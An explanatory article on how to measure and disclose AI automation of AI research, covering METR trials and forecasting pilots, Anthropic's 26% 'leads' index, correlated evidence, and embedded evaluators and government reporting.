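Trials are the most direct of the five, since they show whether adding a person still improves the result. Many developers refuse to work without AI, but a new trial design avoids this problem. In a pilot published on 30 November 2026, METR randomly assigned participants to Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Each participant had eight hours of active working time to speed up the same fine-tuning script, which gives an existing model extra training. This measures the gain from one model to another instead of the gain over no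 AI. Researchers could multiply the results for successive pairs of models, so three steps of 1.5 times each would imply a total gain of about 3.4 times, but only for tasks like the ones they tested.

None of these metrics shows who decides what is worth researching. To find out, Chan and colleagues propose surveying staff whenever a company makes a major decision, such as launching a large training run or dividing computing power among teams. One question would be whether people adopted AI's recommendations without significant changes. However, researchers might understate AI's role to protect their reputations.

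The metrics could also miss the most important change. Chan and colleagues note that when AI takes over the last task that only people could do, progress could speed up dramatically while the metrics barely change. A company therefore needs to track its rate of progress as well as the metrics.

### Why more data might not settle the dispute

Toner and colleagues drew up a broader list of indicators from their July 2025 workshop, covering general AI abilities, benchmarks for AI R&D and signs of automation inside companies. They marked three as both especially feasible and especially valuable to collect: the length of task AI can complete, direct measurements of AI R&D progress, and the impressions of researchers at AI companies. They also wanted to know how well AI handles messy tasks and learns new skills on the job, but good measures of these barely existed.

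Some of the proposed indicators concern higher-level research tasks. A company could report how much computing power goes to experiments that AI designed, which would show how far its leaders trust AI's judgement. It could estimate the fraction of improvements for which AI would deserve first authorship. If it laid off junior engineers while hiring more research scientists, it would presumably expect to automate engineering soon but not science.

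The workshop report also proposes testing breadth by checking whether AI systems need less data to learn unfamiliar tasks as AI R&D becomes more automated. If they still needed expensive new data for every field, a company might fully automate its own research without achieving general research automation.

Better data may not settle the dispute, because the workshop showed that each side can fit new results to its assumptions. Toner and colleagues note that even if research went a long time without hitting a bottleneck, an observer couldn't tell whether there were none or whether research just hadn't reached them yet.

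### How to fix a prediction in advance

One remedy is for both sides to state beforehand how likely they think a result is. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* describes an attempt at this, which METR and the Forecasting Research Institute ran in August 2025. They asked 8 specialists in AI forecasting and 10 "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, how likely AI progress was to triple in speed before 2029.

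The pilot measured progress as growth in effective compute, which combines larger training runs and better algorithms in one number. This growth is the factor by which developers would have had to increase an old model's training compute to match a new model, using only the algorithms of the old model's time and about three months to adapt them. If the new model uses twice the training compute, and its algorithms need half as much for the same performance, effective compute has grown fourfold. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes how Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast used the idea to convert better algorithms into an equivalent increase in training compute.

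The exact question was whether effective compute would grow as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024. Because growth compounds, the yearly growth factor would have to be cubed rather than tripled. For example, if effective compute had grown tenfold a year, it would have grown a million-fold over the six years, and matching that in two years would take 1,000-fold growth a year.

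The specialists' median forecast was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%. Participants also gave forecasts on the condition that AI did better than human researchers at open-ended projects lasting a month. Those medians were 20.5% for the specialists and 18% for the superforecasters, so such performance would resolve most of the disagreement. The superforecasters' odds would rise from 0.087 to 0.22, a likelihood ratio of about 2.5 to 1 in favour of the acceleration. The specialists' ratio is almost exactly 1.

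Both the specialists and the superforecasters thought they would learn little from AI beating people at RE-Bench, a set of day-long research engineering tasks, because many already expected this by 2027. If a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers, the specialists would consider a threefold acceleration more likely than not, but some superforecasters would remain much more sceptical. The medians are fragile because there were only 18 participants, and their answers to some questions differed by several orders of magnitude.

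#### One question, several readings

METR worded the question carefully, but the participants' written reasoning suggested that some understood the concepts differently. The specialists generally thought a threefold acceleration implied artificial general intelligence (AI roughly as capable as people in every area), while the superforecasters were divided.

The baseline could also cause confusion. METR's introduction describes the acceleration as fitting the three years of progress from before ChatGPT to GPT-5 into every year, but the formal question uses progress from 2018 to 2024 as the baseline. AI progress appears to have sped up in 2024, so tripling the more recent rate would be harder.

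The same problem affects Anthropic's threshold of two years' progress in one. Chan and colleagues quote it as referring to progress in 2018–2024, but METR's estimate of a doubling uses a later baseline of March 2024 to October 2025. The same pace could therefore be close to the threshold on one baseline and well past it on the other.

Even an undisputed threefold acceleration would not show that AI had caused it, because effective compute also grows when a company buys more chips. When METR asked about the components separately, both groups thought that physical computing power was unlikely to accelerate rapidly and that improvements in post-training (the work done on a model after pretraining) were the most likely to accelerate. A prediction meant to distinguish the two explanations should likewise separate better algorithms from extra hardware, and include any expected change in the number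 of researchers.

It also needs named judges. The pilot relied on a theoretical panel of experts to decide when two models were equally good, because no single benchmark can compare models of very different ability. The choice of panel could decide the result, so both sides of the dispute should agree on its members before anyone sees the data.

### When two results are one piece of evidence

Suppose a company reports sharp rises in both capital's share of its research spending and its computing for internal agents. Suppose also that each result has a probability of 0.8 under general research automation and 0.4 under tool-amplified progress, a likelihood ratio of 2 to 1. Multiplying the two ratios gives 4 to 1, so someone who began at even odds would now give automation a probability of 80%.

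That is correct only if, under each explanation, seeing one result makes the other no more likely. But a large purchase of chips could produce both. In the extreme case where they always rise together, the probability of seeing both is still 0.8 under automation and 0.4 under tool-amplified progress. The second result then adds no evidence, so the ratio stays at 2 to 1 and the right answer is 67%.

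Most real cases fall in between. The general rule is

ratio for *A* and *B* together = ratio for *A* × ratio for *B* given *A*

If capital's share has already risen, agents' computing might rise with probability 0.9 under automation and 0.75 under tool-amplified progress. The second result then multiplies the odds by only 1.2. The combined odds are 2.4 to 1 in favor of automation, a probability of about 71%.

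An analyst would therefore learn more by checking whether the company had bought chips than by adding a third indicator that depends on the same purchase. If the company had bought none, better tools would be a much less likely explanation for either result. A human–AI trial would also be more informative than a third indicator, because buying chips would not by itself make people's contributions unnecessary.

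Results can agree because of a shared error as well as a shared cause. For example, staff who give AI too much credit for their work could inflate both their survey answers and any automation score the company calculates from their messages.

### What companies gain or lose from the answer

Toner and colleagues give several reasons why companies release little of this information. Collecting it costs money, the details can help competitors, and a company may prefer to share figures that attract investors.

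A finding of acceleration can help or hurt the company being assessed. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when METR published its assessment, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. Investors might welcome faster progress, and the finding supported a September essay in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged the industry to slow down. But it brought Anthropic closer to a threshold that requires stronger safeguards. Chan and colleagues warn that companies might understate automation because they fear government intervention. Outsiders therefore can't correct for bias just by assuming that companies exaggerate.

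#### Voluntary publication

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) gives figures on how much of the company's AI R&D is done by AI, how well people oversee its agents and how it allocates computing power. One figure is the share of work that Claude "leads", which was 26%, up from less than 1% in February. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that Anthropic calculated this share from Slack messages and other internal records, using a scale that Epoch AI developed.

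The 26% depends heavily on where the raters draw the line between the "leads" level and the one below it, where AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. More than 90% of the work was at one of these two levels, so at least 64% was at the lower one. If slightly more generous raters had moved a quarter of the lower-level work up a level, the figure would have been 42%.

*Anthropic公开AI研发自动化数据，透明化压力给到OpenAI等竞品* (吕, 2026) reports that Anthropic concedes the boundary is subjective. Business Today reports that the company also acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work. The rise from 1% to 26% is too large to dismiss as a matter of wording, but outsiders would need to see the rating instructions and a sample of rated work to judge how much of it is real.

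Engadget's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic believes other leading developers could reproduce the index with their own data and outside validation. Comparisons would be unreliable until the companies agreed on definitions. Some improvements would take almost no effort. For example, in a post for Redwood Research, Ryan Greenblatt asked Anthropic to publish the wording of its productivity survey and how long people had spent answering it. Anthropic also plans to publish its figures regularly, which would make it harder to leave out an unfavorable month unnoticed.

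#### Embedded evaluators

Outside experts can check a company's published argument, but they learn much more by working with its data. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that Anthropic's February risk report relied substantially on nonpublic evidence, including internal tests and monitoring for signs of acceleration. METR had seen some of this evidence, but only through other work with the company. METR had the internal data for its later assessment, but Anthropic's redactions kept most of the key evidence from readers.

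In September, Anthropic said it would embed evaluators from several organisations to monitor metrics like those it had just published. The evaluators would have access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. In October, the company announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff had employee-like access. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions.

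This is the strongest arrangement so far for catching the distortions in the table. An embedded evaluator could recalculate the automation index from the original records, check whether researchers had moved to product teams only on paper, and ask staff what an agent had contributed.

But the evaluators can't do this work without access that a company could withdraw. This is true even of METR, which has money of its own. The nonprofit's *Updates* reports that it raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026.

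People who want a company's secrets can also target its evaluators. Earlier in 2026, attackers stole a METR key for using public models and later probed its systems, though METR believes they obtained no sensitive information. Relying on one evaluator is also risky because a flaw in its methods could make several apparently separate findings wrong together. METR, for example, has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports, assessed Anthropic's acceleration and tested agent monitoring at both Anthropic and OpenAI. Evaluators from other organisations would reduce that risk if they did their own analysis.

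#### Confidential reporting to governments

Unlike an evaluator, a government could require every company to report the same figures. In March 2025 METR recommended that the US government measure how far leading developers had automated their research. Toner and colleagues found in January 2026 that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI and California's law on frontier AI did little to reveal indicators of this automation. The California law requires large developers to describe how they manage catastrophic risks from using their own models internally, but these descriptions don't measure how far research has been automated.

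The US government could start with voluntary partnerships through its Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or use the Defense Production Act to compel companies to share information. Toner and colleagues suggest that companies disclose sensitive details to the government and general figures to the public. But if disclosure became a legal duty, lawyers might take control of the conversations in which companies now informally share some information with officials. A list of indicators written into law could also go out of date.

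Chan and colleagues propose confidential reports on the distribution of computing power and capital's share of spending, perhaps published only as industry-wide totals or averages. An average would protect each company's secrets, but it could hide a high figure at the company that matters most. If AI led 60% of research at one company and 10% at each of four others, the average would be 20%.

Confidential reporting is the least developed of these arrangements in the United States, where the Trump administration has encouraged AI companies to police themselves, according to Scripps News. Employees could fill part of the gap if the law protected them for reporting dangerous but legal developments. Toner and colleagues note that most existing whistleblower protections cover only illegal conduct.

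A company and its evaluators could also reduce the damage from redactions without waiting for new laws. Before the evaluation began, both sides could agree on a short list of figures to publish, such as the growth in research staff, the growth in computing power and the change in the rate of progress. The company could still protect the details of its methods, but it could not withhold a figure because it disliked the result.
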